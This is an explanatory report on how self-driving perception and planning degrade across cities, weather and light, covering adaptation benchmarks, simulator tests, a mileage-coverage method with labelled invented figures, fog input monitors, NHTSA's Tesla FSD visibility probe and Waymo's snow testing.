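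But labelling lidar points is slow, so most research tries to do without it. The table shows how much of each gap Jaritz and colleagues closed when their camera and lidar networks learned from each other on unlabelled local recordings.

| Move and sensor | Source-only | Adapted without labels | Oracle | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night, camera | 47.8 | 57.6 | 61.5 | 72% |
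| USA to Singapore, camera | 58.4 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 51% |
| USA to Singapore, lidar | 62.8 | 65.4 | 76.0 | 20% |
| A2D2 to SemanticKITTI, camera | 34.2 | 41.2 | 59.3 | 28% |
| A2D2 to SemanticKITTI, lidar | 35.9 | 49.8 | 71.9 | 39% |

The camera network's drop in performance at night, the case that best isolates a change in light, was the easiest to repair. This is probably because the lidar network still works at night, so its predictions can help train the camera network to recognize a car when only its headlights are visible. In Singapore, both networks perform poorly, so neither produces reliable predictions for training the other.

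In Singapore, simply averaging the predictions of the two source-only networks gives 68.2, which beats the adapted camera network without any adaptation. At night the same average gives 63.3, worse than the lidar alone at 68.8. Averaging helps when the two sensors make different mistakes, but it lowers the score when one of them has failed.

### Later results with foundation models

Later methods use visual foundation models, which are image networks trained on huge general collections of pictures. *Visual Foundation Models Boost Cross-Modal Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for 3D Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two of them, SEEM and SAM. SEEM labels the unlabelled Singapore pictures, and the method averages its predictions with those of the camera network to get better training labels. SAM outlines regions in a picture. The method pastes some of these regions, with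 their lidar points, from a Singapore scene into an American one, so that the networks train on a mixture of both countries.

The camera network reached 70.0 in Singapore, which closes about two-thirds of the gap. The lidar network reached 65.6, barely more than in 2021.

Wu and colleagues scored 71.7 and 65.6 on the same test with a method that fuses the two sensors' data inside the network. On the night test, their camera score was 68.9, above the camera oracle's 61.5. Their camera branch also takes in lidar features, so the fair comparison is with a system that uses both sensors, not with a camera alone. In Singapore, both 2024 methods score 72.3 when they average the camera and lidar predictions, compared with 79.6 for the averaged oracles and 68.2 with no adaptation.

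Since 2021, the lidar's loss in Singapore has shrunk considerably for vehicles and people but barely changed for roads, sidewalks and plants, so it doesn't prove that shape is harder to adapt to than colour. For vehicles and people, Wu and colleagues list a lidar score of 57.2 in Singapore for MoPA, another method that uses SAM. The source-only network scores about 47 on those classes and the oracle 63.8, so MoPA recovers roughly 60% of the gap. The two groups of classes may differ because SAM is better at outlining objects such as motorcycles than at finding where a sidewalk ends.

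*Exploring Modality Guidance to Enhance VFM-based Feature Fusion for UDA* (2025) extends the use of foundation models, and *UniD-Shift* (2026) again trains in the USA and tests in Singapore. *SAM-guided Pseudo Label Enhancement for Multi-modal 3D Semantic Segmentation* (2025) attributes the gap between the two countries mainly to their different infrastructure. This agrees with the argument based on the lidar's small loss at night, but the paper offers it as the reason for its choice of five classes, not as a measured result.

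All the later scores come from a small test. The 2,929 Singapore frames amount to about 73 clips of 20 seconds each. Researchers have been choosing between methods on those clips for years, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other streets.

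## Comparing appearance with road layout and behaviour in driving tests

The segmentation gaps between the USA and Singapore are measured in mislabelled points, but a car can mislabel a hedge and still drive well, or label everything correctly and turn into the wrong lane. Driving tests score where the car goes, so they can compare the effects of a change in light and a change in road layout on the same scale.

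The most demanding kind of driving test is the closed-loop test, in which the system's own steering and speed determine what it sees next. If the car drifts slightly to the left, the next picture shows the road from further left, and a system that has never seen that view may drift more. Small errors can grow this way until the car leaves the road.

### Five factors in one simulator

Mallak and Maalouf ran closed-loop tests of this kind in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, published in February 2026. They used VISTA, a simulator that builds its images from recordings of real drives. When the simulated car strays from the real car's path, VISTA reprojects the recorded images to show the view from the new position. These images look more realistic than CARLA's rendered streets, but VISTA can show a road in snow only if someone has recorded it in snow.

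Mallak and Maalouf describe each test by five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day, and whether the other agents are cars or animals. They tested policies, which are networks that turn a camera image directly into steering and throttle commands. Most were trained on 14 recorded drives along rural roads on dry summer days, with cars as the other agents. Mallak and Maalouf then changed one, two or three factors and ran 100 episodes in each new condition.

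An episode lasts 200 steps at 30 steps per second, which is less than seven seconds, or about 93 metres at 50 km/h. A policy succeeds if it gets to the end without an early stop. The test therefore shows whether a policy can stay on the road, but is weak evidence of whether it can cross a junction.

Among the policies trained from scratch, the most successful was a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another. It succeeded in 57% of episodes on average across the changed conditions, compared with 40% for a convolutional network and 37% for a simpler fully connected one.

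For each change, the table shows the average loss across policies and the loss for one policy that uses image features from BLIP-2, a large model trained on pictures and text.

| Change | Average loss in success | Loss with BLIP-2 features |
|---|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31% | 39% |
| Day to night | 31% | 8% |
| Summer to spring | 15% | 2% |
| Cars to animals | 10% | 3% |
| Summer to autumn | 10% | 3% |
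| Dry to rain | 7% | not tested alone |
| Dry summer to snowy winter | not given | 1% |

Going by the averages, darkness reduces performance as much as a move from rural to urban roads. But that move changes appearance as well as geometry. Buildings replace trees, and there is more clutter and more things for it to hide, so some of the 31% drop comes from appearance.

The season results are erratic. Performance fell 15% in a move from summer to spring but 85% in a move from autumn to spring, and it's hard to see why spring should look so much less like autumn than like summer. The only autumn-trained policy that Mallak and Maalouf describe learned from a single drive, so the 85% drop may have more to do with that drive than with the change of season.

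### What better image features change

BLIP-2, CLIP and DINO are visual foundation models, like SEEM and SAM. Mallak and Maalouf left these models unchanged, used them to convert each patch of the camera image into a list of numbers, and trained only a small policy on those numbers. Average success rose from 57% to 84% with DINO, 86% with CLIP and 88% with BLIP-2. A plausible reason is that the models were trained on images of roads in many kinds of light, so the numbers they produce for a road edge change little between noon and midnight.

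The factors rank differently for the policy that used BLIP-2 features. After training only on dry summer days, it succeeded in 99.1% of episodes in winter snow and 92.1% at night, but in 60.6% in urban scenes by day, a larger drop than the average policy's. Across all the published conditions, its mean success rate was 96% for the nine rural ones and 77% for the six urban ones.

However, BLIP-2 was slow. It took about 2.4 seconds per image on the researchers' hardware, and a car at 50 km/h travels 33 metres in that time. The policy with DINO features took about 40 milliseconds, which is much closer to being usable in a car.

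In this simulator, better features removed most of the loss from season, snow and darkness, but the urban loss remained. This would be strong evidence on whether to worry about climate or streets if the urban figures were more believable.

### How many drives stand behind each number?

The same BLIP-2 policy succeeded in 60.6% of urban episodes on dry days, 80.7% in rain and 84.8% at night. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may bring out useful edges in the dark, but that doesn't explain the higher success rate in rain. It seems more likely that the daytime recordings come from harder streets, with tighter bends or narrower lanes.

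They don't report how many drives each test condition contains or whether the seasons share any roads. A hundred episodes could all start at different points along one or two drives, and the score would then mostly reflect performance on those streets. The seasonal localization tests avoided this problem by repeating one route all year.

Several of the study's other conclusions run into the same trouble:

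- The BLIP-2 policy did slightly better with three factors changed (89.8%) than with two (87.6%), which Mallak and Maalouf take as evidence that the effects of different factors don't simply add up. But the three-factor average covers only three conditions, one of them an easy rural road in snow, while the two-factor average includes a hard urban one.
- A policy trained in winter snow succeeded in 98% of episodes after a single change, far more than policies trained in summer or spring. On the published list of conditions, only one differs from winter snow by a single factor, and it swaps cars for animals on a snowy rural road. If the winter policy faced the same list, that is all the 98% shows.
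- The paper credits extra training drives with a gain of 11.8 points, but it compares five spring drives with 14 summer ones. Five summer drives already gave 52.4%, so the like-for-like gain is 4.8 points.

Adding rural night drives to the training data raised success in daytime urban scenes from 60.6% to 70.1%, without any urban images. If city layout were the only difficulty, rural night drives should hardly have helped. But the added drives may also have included new bends, so this result doesn't separate the effects of appearance and road layout.

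### Moving a planner between Boston and Singapore

Three recent papers test complete camera-based planners in one of the two nuScenes cities after training them in the other. Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025), in *RoCA*, trained planners in Boston and tested them in Singapore. Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CityGen*, trained in Singapore and tested in Boston. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested a Boston-trained planner in three districts of Singapore.

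All three use open-loop scores here. The planner receives recorded images and proposes a path for the next few seconds, but that path does not affect the images that follow. Planning error is the average distance between the proposed path and the one the human driver took. The collision rate is how often the proposed path would hit a recorded road user.

| Paper | Planner trained in | Tested in | Planning error | Collision rate |
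|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yasarla and colleagues | Boston | Singapore | 0.90 m | 0.17% |
| | Boston, then Singapore | Singapore | 0.54 m | 0.11% |
| Qian and colleagues | Singapore | Boston | 1.05 m | 0.44% |
| | both cities | Boston | 0.87 m | 0.37% |
| Fang and colleagues | Boston | Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| | Boston | Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| | Boston | One-North, Singapore | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
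| | Boston | Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

(Scoring rules and planners differ, so the rows are comparable only within a paper. For Yasarla and colleagues, the table leaves out the move from Singapore to Boston, because they print identical figures for all driving and for turns alone.)

The losses are large, but each combines the effects of appearance, road layout, the side of the road and driving habits. Flipping the pictures and maps from one city would remove the difference in driving side, though it would also make street signs appear backwards. None of the three papers reports such a test.

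The collision rate in Holland Village is five times that in Queenstown, though both Singapore districts have the same climate and left-hand traffic. Tropical light and driving on the left therefore can't explain the difference. It may come from local conditions, such as busier streets or a larger share of night driving, or it could be chance.

Differences in collision rates may well be due to chance. Fang and colleagues also tested their Boston-trained planner on Singapore's most interactive scenes, which made up less than 5% of that city's test data. Its collision rate was 1.15% on the original images, 0.51% with synthetic fog and 0.19% with altered brightness. Fog doesn't make crowded streets safer, so there were probably too few collisions to compare the rates reliably.

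Planning error has a different weakness, since a planner can do well on it with almost no information about the car's surroundings. Yasarla and colleagues list an error of 0.66 metres for AD-MLP, which receives the car's own recent motion but no images. SparseDrive, which also uses cameras, has an error of 0.65 metres. Most driving in nuScenes is simple enough that continuing the current motion is a good guess. On turns, where it isn't, the errors are 1.13 metres for AD-MLP and 0.85 metres for SparseDrive.

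### Planners on edited images

Some of the same papers test planners on images edited to change only appearance. In tests by Fang and colleagues, a SparseDrive planner trained on both cities had an error of about 0.6 metres on clean images. At the harshest setting, the error was 0.63 metres with fog, 0.82 with brightness changes and 0.85 with snow. Snow therefore added about 0.25 metres, while moving the Boston-trained planner to Singapore added 0.45 to 0.71 metres.

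Singapore's daylight is surely a milder change than the heaviest synthetic snow, so most of the loss in Singapore probably has other causes. This is the same argument as the one from the lidar network's small loss at night, and it has a similar weak point, because a planner that relies on its own speed can ignore bad images but not an unfamiliar junction. The Boston-trained planner had also seen only about half as much data.

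Yasarla and colleagues report a significant drop in SparseDrive's performance on artificially darkened images, but their figures don't obviously support this. Its planning error was 0.58 metres on the darkened images, lower than the 0.65 metres on the originals, and its collision rate was almost unchanged. Motion blur, by contrast, raised the error to 0.73 metres and the collision rate from 0.14% to 0.37%.

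However, open-loop scores may understate how much appearance matters. In the open-loop test by Fang and colleagues, heavy camera noise raised SparseDrive's planning error by a third. In their closed-loop test, a newer version of the planner completed six of ten routes on clean images and only one with the noise. Ten routes is a small sample, and camera noise differs from weather, but the contrast is what one would expect if errors build up when the planner's own steering moves the car.

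Their paper is mainly about repairing such losses during the drive. The method adjusts about 0.01% of the planner's parameters, pushing its detections towards higher confidence and comparing its earlier plans with how the car actually moved. In Singapore, it removed 10% to 36% of the added planning error without labels. Because the adjustments affect both perception and planning, the improvement doesn't show which of them had failed.

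### Boston's look on Singapore's streets

CityGen comes closest to changing appearance alone. Qian and colleagues take a labelled scene from Singapore and keep only the lane lines and the boxes around vehicles and people, drawn from each camera's viewpoint. A vision-language model describes unlabelled pictures of Boston, and an image generator combines that description with the Singapore lines and boxes to make a new scene. The Singapore labels still fit, so networks can train on the generated pictures before they train on the real Singapore ones.

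The most informative comparison replaces the Boston descriptions with Singapore ones and leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

| Training data | Detection (mAP) | Segmentation (mIoU) | Planning error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real Singapore | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.05 m | 0.44% |
| Real Singapore, synthetic scenes in Singapore style | 11.2 | 46.1 | 1.17 m | 0.44% |
| Real Singapore, synthetic scenes in Boston style | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.98 m | 0.35% |
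| Real data from both cities | 16.5 | 76.0 | 0.87 m | 0.37% |

All the tests are in Boston. Changing the style accounted for 1.8 points in detection, or 29% of the gap between the first and last rows, and 4.7 points in segmentation, or 15% of the gap. Street layout matters more in segmentation, probably because the segmentation network produces an overhead map of the scene.

Switching the synthetic scenes from Singapore style to Boston style appears to improve planning by 0.19 metres. That figure can't be the share of the gap due to appearance, because the whole gap is only 0.17 metres. Part of it is harm that the Boston style avoided, since adding synthetic scenes in Singapore style made the planner worse than adding none. Compared with the planner trained only on real Singapore data, CityGen closed about a third of the gap.

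Collision rates do not help compare the effects of appearance with those of road layout and behaviour. The CityGen planner had a lower collision rate than the planner trained on real data from both cities, and a version trained on half the real Singapore data had an even lower rate, 0.33%.

The 15% and 29% figures could underestimate how much appearance contributes to the perception loss, because the generator reproduces Boston's appearance imperfectly. The reference in the last row also trained on more than twice as many real samples, so some of the gap comes from a shortage of data. The figures could also be too high. Lane lines and boxes don't fix the shapes of buildings and trees, so images generated in the Boston style may include some of Boston's geometry too. The experiment still supports the conclusion that appearance accounts for a real part of the perception loss, and that most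 of the loss remains when Boston's appearance is applied to another city's streets.

### Predicting traffic without pictures

Another way to separate the causes is to test a system that receives a map and the positions of road users instead of images. Palm trees and low sun can't affect its input, so any drop in performance in a new city must have another cause.

*Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of this kind, with 600,000 scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. Models trained on dry days in Moscow receive five seconds of motion and a detailed map, and predict where vehicles will go in the next five seconds. The final test compares other dry Moscow scenes with scenes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, that include rain and snow.

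The score is the average distance between the actual path and the best of up to five predicted paths. For one simple model, it rose from 0.83 metres in Moscow to 1.08 metres in the new cities. Across the four models in the main comparison, it rose by 24% to 31%. In a development set from three other places, two in Russia and one in Israel, the increase was only 9% to 17%.

A change of city can therefore make a model perform considerably worse even without camera images as input. But the city and the precipitation change together, and rain alters how people drive. Rain may also affect the results indirectly, since the positions presumably come from the cars' own perception systems, which it can degrade. The increases are in raw loss and don't measure domain gaps, because no model was trained in Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor for comparison.

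The dataset would allow a cleaner test, because Malinin and colleagues supply tools for dividing it differently. One could compare dry Moscow with dry Tel Aviv, and then dry with wet weather in the same city. Later work still uses the original division. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), which tries to recognise unfamiliar scenes automatically, calls the differences in that division environmental rather than behavioural. That label is misleading for a model that receives no images, because the environment can affect its input only through the map and the way things move. *ControlledShifts* (2026) also uses tracks and a map, and tests prediction models on more targeted changes.

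### Driving in Singapore on a map alone

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* applies the image-free approach to closed-loop driving. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues trained a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 Boston scenes and then had it drive in 800 Singapore scenes, each lasting nine seconds. The policy's input is six numbers for the car itself, six for each of up to 63 other vehicles and 13 for each of up to 200 pieces of road. These add up to 2,984 numbers, which matches the input size they report, so the input includes no camera data.

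The Boston policy reached its goal in 42% of cases in Singapore. A policy trained in the same way on Singapore scenes reached it in 55%. The domain gap is thus about 13 points, and none of it comes from appearance. (Success means getting within two metres of the goal in time. A car that clips another on the way and still arrives counts as a success, so the figure is about finding the way more than about safety.)

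Most of the failures involved leaving the road. The Boston policy left the road and missed its goal in 36% of all cases, ran out of time in about 20%, and collided without leaving the road in about 1%. In one clear example of the opposite move, a Singapore-trained car in Boston drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. Better perception would not have helped, because the car already had the exact position of every other car and lane.

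The paper's own method, NOMAD, then adapts the Boston policy by having copies of it drive among one another on Singapore's map, with rewards for reaching goals and penalties for crashing or leaving the road. This raised the success rate to about 92%. Some of the gain came from practice alone, since the same training on Boston's roads also improved the success rate in Singapore. That rate levelled off much lower, however, so the rest of the gain came from training on Singapore's map.

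The main test can't show how much local driving habits matter, even though NOMAD does well in it without ever seeing a Singaporean driver. The policy under test controls every moving vehicle, so the other cars share its habits, wherever it learned them. The 13-point gap therefore measures almost only the effect of road layout and which side of the road cars drive on. A policy that scores 92% among copies of itself could still misjudge a human driver who expects it to give way.

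## Deciding whether evidence from one climate covers another

An operator with millions of miles in one region needs to know how many of them count in the next. The total is little help, because it mixes conditions that both regions share with conditions that only one of them has. It works better to compare the regions one condition at a time:

1. List the target region's conditions and the hours each takes up in each month, using the solar formulas, airport reports, snow-depth records and satellite greenness. Include combinations, such as snow at night.
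2. For each condition, count the miles and the separate days in the source evidence. Leave out drives with different sensors or much older software.
3. Test the conditions that have too little evidence, using closed courses, supervised drives in the target region, and images that change one factor at a time.
4. Keep the cars out of any condition that they fail or that nobody has tested. The operator can restrict the operating domain (the places, weather, light and road types in which the system is designed to drive) or wait for the season that would supply the evidence.
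5. Check that a car can tell when it has entered a condition it should avoid.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose failures happen at random, at a rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is exp(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A clean record over n miles therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate above 3/n. (The 3 is −ln 0.05, the same number that links fog density to the meteorological optical range.) If the fleet will drive m miles a year in that condition, then

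failures a year not ruled out = 3 × m / n

An invented operator has driven ten million miles in mild cities. It plans to drive two million miles a year in the city from the snow estimates, where snow falls for 2% of the year and lies on the ground for 15%. A failure here means the car misses something in its path and a safety driver has to brake. The operator has had no failures in any of the conditions in the table below, and will accept up to ten a year in each. Every number in the table is invented or follows from invented numbers, and the conditions overlap.

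| Condition | Miles a year in the new city | Miles on record | Failures a year not ruled out | Extra clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry night | 700,000 | 3,900,000 | 0.5 | none |
| Fog below 400 metres | 6,000 | 21,000 | 0.9 | none |
| Low sun and bare trees | 240,000 | 60,000 | 12 | 12,000 |
| Falling snow | 40,000 | 1,800 | 67 | 10,200 |
| Lying snow | 300,000 | 5,200 | 173 | 84,800 |
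| Falling snow at night | 20,000 | 300 | 200 | 5,700 |

About 1,800 of the ten million miles (0.018%) were driven in falling snow. The new fleet's cars would together drive an average of 228 miles each hour, so they would pass that total in their first eight hours of snowfall. The 67 failures are not a forecast, and the true number may be zero, but the record is too short to tell.

The figures in the last column can be converted into testing time. Twenty test cars, each driving 100 miles a day at 15 miles per hour, would collect the missing low-sun miles in six winter days. The falling-snow miles would take 34 hours of snowfall, about a fifth of what the city gets in a year. But the miles on lying snow would take 42 days, and the city has only 55 days of snow cover a year. After a mild winter, the operator might have to test for another year or suspend service whenever snow covers the streets.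 It could still start service in spring and run through the summer while it waits for more snow.

The second step also counts separate days because mileage overstates the evidence when it comes from only a few storms. Those twenty cars would drive 1,800 miles in a single six-hour storm, all in one kind of snow at roughly one temperature.

American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every half a million miles. By the same formula, the operator's cars would need to drive 1.5 million miles in falling snow without one to show that they do at least as well there, which would take its fleet 37 years. Evidence about serious crashes in rare weather therefore has to come from smaller, more frequent failures and from simulation.

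### Why the car has to notice the fog itself

Operators can use forecasts to keep a fleet in the depot before a snowstorm. But forecasts are far too coarse to predict a fog bank in a dip, a wall of dust, or the low sun that appears as a car turns a corner, so the car has to detect these itself.

A self-driving system also has to recognise conditions such as fog early. A car at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres a second. If the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond to a warning and then brakes hard at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 133 metres to stop. In fog with a meteorological optical range of 100 metres, a stopped truck 133 metres away keeps only 2% of its contrast. A system that waits for its camera to detect the truck will react too late, so it has to react to the fog.

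When fog hides a truck, an object detector gives the same output as it would for an empty road, so the car needs a separate check on whether the picture is good enough to trust.

### How an input monitor works

An input monitor compares each new picture with the pictures on which the driving system was trained. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested a design that needs no access to the driving system's own networks:

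1. A vision foundation model converts every training picture into a list of numbers, 768 of them in the version that did best.
2. A second model learns where those lists lie. The most successful type was a normalising flow, a network that reshapes the cloud of training lists, reversibly, into a simple bell-shaped one.
3. For a new picture with the list f, the monitor calculates how densely the training pictures fill that neighbourhood:

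   log p(f) = log N(g(f)) + log |det J(f)|

Here g is the flow's reshaping and N is the height of the bell-shaped cloud at the new point. The last term corrects for how much the reshaping stretches or squeezes the space there. If the result falls below a threshold, the monitor rejects the picture as unfamiliar.

The training images came from Cityscapes, plus ACDC's clear-weather images for the tests on ACDC. Keser and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar ones that also passed. The table gives that share, where lower is better, for one version each of three foundation models, all with a normalising flow.

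| Unfamiliar pictures | Grounding DINO | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fog (ACDC) | 8% | 4% | 46% |
| Real night (ACDC) | 2% | 23% | 31% |
| Real rain (ACDC) | 35% | 22% | 58% |
| Real snow (ACDC) | 4% | 3% | 28% |
| Light synthetic fog | 36% | 67% | 83% |
| Dense synthetic fog | 0% | 21% | 54% |
| Synthetic lens flare | 5% | 47% | 80% |

Grounding DINO, a model built to find objects from text descriptions, performed best overall, but it failed to flag a third of the rainy images. It flagged every image in another set with synthetic raindrops on the lens, so it seems to detect water on the camera more reliably than a wet street. Its failure to flag light fog may not matter much, since light fog does little to impair a detector.

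The results for fog, rain and snow could overstate how well the monitors work, because ACDC's camera was behind the windscreen only on those drives and a monitor might have been reacting partly to the glass. But at night, when the camera was not behind the windscreen, Grounding DINO missed only 2%.

A monitor that used Grounding DINO with a flow rejected every picture from India. That is a perfect score in the benchmark, but a car can't drive in a new city if its monitor rejects every picture there. Before moving cars to a new country, the operator has to add ordinary local pictures to the monitor's training set and then check that it still rejects bad ones.

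Unfamiliar does not always mean dangerous. Keser and colleagues ran a Cityscapes-trained segmentation network on the Indian pictures and used the monitor to discard the least familiar ones.

| Indian pictures kept | mIoU |
|---|---|
| All | 43.6 |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7 |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4 |

The score rose at every step, so the monitor picks out pictures on which the network makes more mistakes. But it predicts errors only weakly, since throwing away three-quarters of the pictures raised the score by less than six points.

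False alarms are a bigger problem where bad weather is rare. Suppose a car drives 1,000 hours in a city that is foggy 0.4% of the time, the share at San Francisco's airport. With Grounding DINO's real-fog figures, the monitor would flag 3.7 of the four foggy hours and about 50 of the 996 clear ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove only some of the false ones, because consecutive frames look so alike that the monitor tends to make the same error on each. A direct measurement, such as how far away the lidar still gets echoes from the road, would be a useful second check.

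### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must supervise it and remains responsible. It senses the road only with cameras. Since October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, has been examining what happens when those cameras can't see well.

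In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, covering about 2.4 million vehicles after four crashes. In each crash, a Tesla had entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another caused an injury.

NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA document that opened the analysis, counts 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. Investigators were looking at six more recent crashes that might be related.

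In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026, it was a failure to detect that the system's performance had degraded and to warn the driver. Under the 2026 allegation, a camera's inability to see through dust is a defect only if the car fails to detect it.

Tesla has had software for detecting when its cameras are impaired since mid-2021, when it began to drop radar from its cars. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these examples of the empty-road problem, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

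The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the warning software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla has also claimed a more complete fix for glare. According to NHTSA's closing summary of the first stage, Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software reads the camera's raw values instead of a finished picture. Raw values can preserve differences in brightness that picture processing discards, so the technique may well help. But it can't recover anything from a pixel that has already saturated, and fog and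 dust are a separate problem from glare.

Tesla's general position is that FSD takes over the most stressful parts of driving, but drivers must pay attention and step in when needed. This is reasonable up to a point, but a person can often see well enough through glare that has blinded a camera, and then has no reason to suspect that the car can't. In such cases, the driver depends on the car's warning.

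On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 detailed questions, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). They leave out conditions that the car can clear, such as ordinary rain with its wipers or darkness with its headlights. A crash counts if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. Many of the questions ask for just what a coverage table needs:

- the miles driven each month in each driving mode;
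- the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust;
- the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare;
- the time from the first view of the obscured area to the alert, and from the alert to the system switching off;
- the conditions that the system cannot recognise at all.

NHTSA also asks Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and asks why a 2024 update turned the degraded-performance alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks whether some public statements are accurate. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions" in reply to a post about FSD's trouble with fog, rain and direct sun.

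Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on photon counting, the radar document and the individual crashes. As of early December 2026, the agency appears to have announced neither a finding nor a recall.

Much of the evidence may never become public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla asked to keep one earlier response entirely confidential, which left no public version. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) sought the same protection for material on eight incidents.

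Secrecy also limits what anyone can learn from newer crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes redacted federal records of three deadly crashes in which one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems was reported as engaged. No public information connects these crashes with poor visibility, so they don't belong with the nine.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles those vehicles drove on FSD in glare, fog or dust. Tesla told the agency that gaps in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for such crashes, so the count may also be too low. The file is good evidence that the warnings failed in particular cases, but not of how often they fail.

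### Waymo's preparations for snow

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so in bad conditions they have to slow down, stop or stay in the depot. *Creating an all-weather Driver* (October 2025) describes Waymo's approach to winter, which resembles the coverage procedure.

Waymo sorts winter into separate conditions, such as falling snow, slush, tyre tracks, icy patches and ploughed roads, and has collected examples of them in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It also adapts its cars for winter, with heating elements and an automated cleaning system to keep the sensors clear, and software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road. When a car detects poor grip, it drives more slowly, brakes and accelerates more gently, and passes the information to the rest of the city's fleet.

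Third, Waymo tests on public roads, on closed courses where cars can lose grip on ice, and in simulation, where it can add snow to Bourbon Street in New Orleans at any time of year. Last, it opens the service with rules about which local conditions the cars may drive in.

Waymo's mileage shows why a large total needs to be broken down by weather. The company reports "tens of thousands of miles" in snow and more than 100 million driverless miles overall. If the snow total were 50,000, that would be one snow mile for every 2,000 driverless miles. Even with no failures, 50,000 miles would rule out only failure rates above one in 17,000 miles. Waymo doesn't report in the post how many storms the snow miles cover or how often a person had to take over.

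Denver was an early test of the method. In *No-mo drivers*, Metzger (2026) reported in July, ten months after Waymo came to the city, that driverless rides were weeks away. Waymo had time for one winter of testing there, and it was unusually dry. In the invented example, a mild winter mainly left the operator with too little snow on the ground to test on. Waymo could make up part of that shortage with its drives in snowier places, but those drives would not include Denver's own streets under snow.

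Public rides began in Denver on 1 September 2026. Prentzel (2026) reported in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* that dozens of cars serve 60 square miles, most of the city. The cars are Ojais, Waymo's newest model, with lidar, radar, 13 cameras and improved cleaning for snow. Starting in September gave the fleet some weeks of mild weather first, but this winter will be the first full one of testing with the public on board.

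Waymo began driverless testing in Detroit in October 2026. Denver and Detroit complement each other because Denver's strong sun usually melts snow within days, while snow in Detroit can lie longer. No results seem to have been published yet from either city's first snow of the season, and the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence that all went well.

### Does experience carry over between cities?

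Waymo says it is building one system for all conditions, so that the software that handles fog in San Francisco can also handle snow in Denver. Some research supports this. Xu and colleagues used Waymo's recordings to test a vehicle detector in Kirkland after training it elsewhere. Its score fell by only half a point in dry weather, though the test included very few dry frames. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulator, a policy with good image features drove through winter snow after training only on dry summer days. Much of what a car learns in Phoenix about cyclists, junctions and impatient drivers should be just as useful in Denver.

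In the same research, rain in Kirkland lowered the detector's score by 21 points. The detector was a 2021 research network, not the system in Waymo's taxis, which also have radar and far more training data, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about today's cars. But the research does show that learning can transfer well between cities and badly between kinds of weather. A hundred million miles driven almost entirely without snow can't show whether the same is true of the current system.

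Equipment is another reason for caution, because older vehicles with a different set of sensors drove those miles. Waymo says the miles informed the new generation, which is a weaker claim than saying they tested it. The second step of the procedure would therefore exclude those miles from the Ojai's record, however much the company learned from them about traffic.

Years of driving in a city don't cover all of its weather. Waymo suspended service across the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 November 2026 as a storm flooded streets, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). It then planned another pause from 23 November because of expected rain and exceptionally high tides. NewsTalk 600 KCOL's *Waymo Pauses San Francisco Service Due To King Tides* (2026) links the second pause to the previous week, when cars stalled in heavy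 rain.

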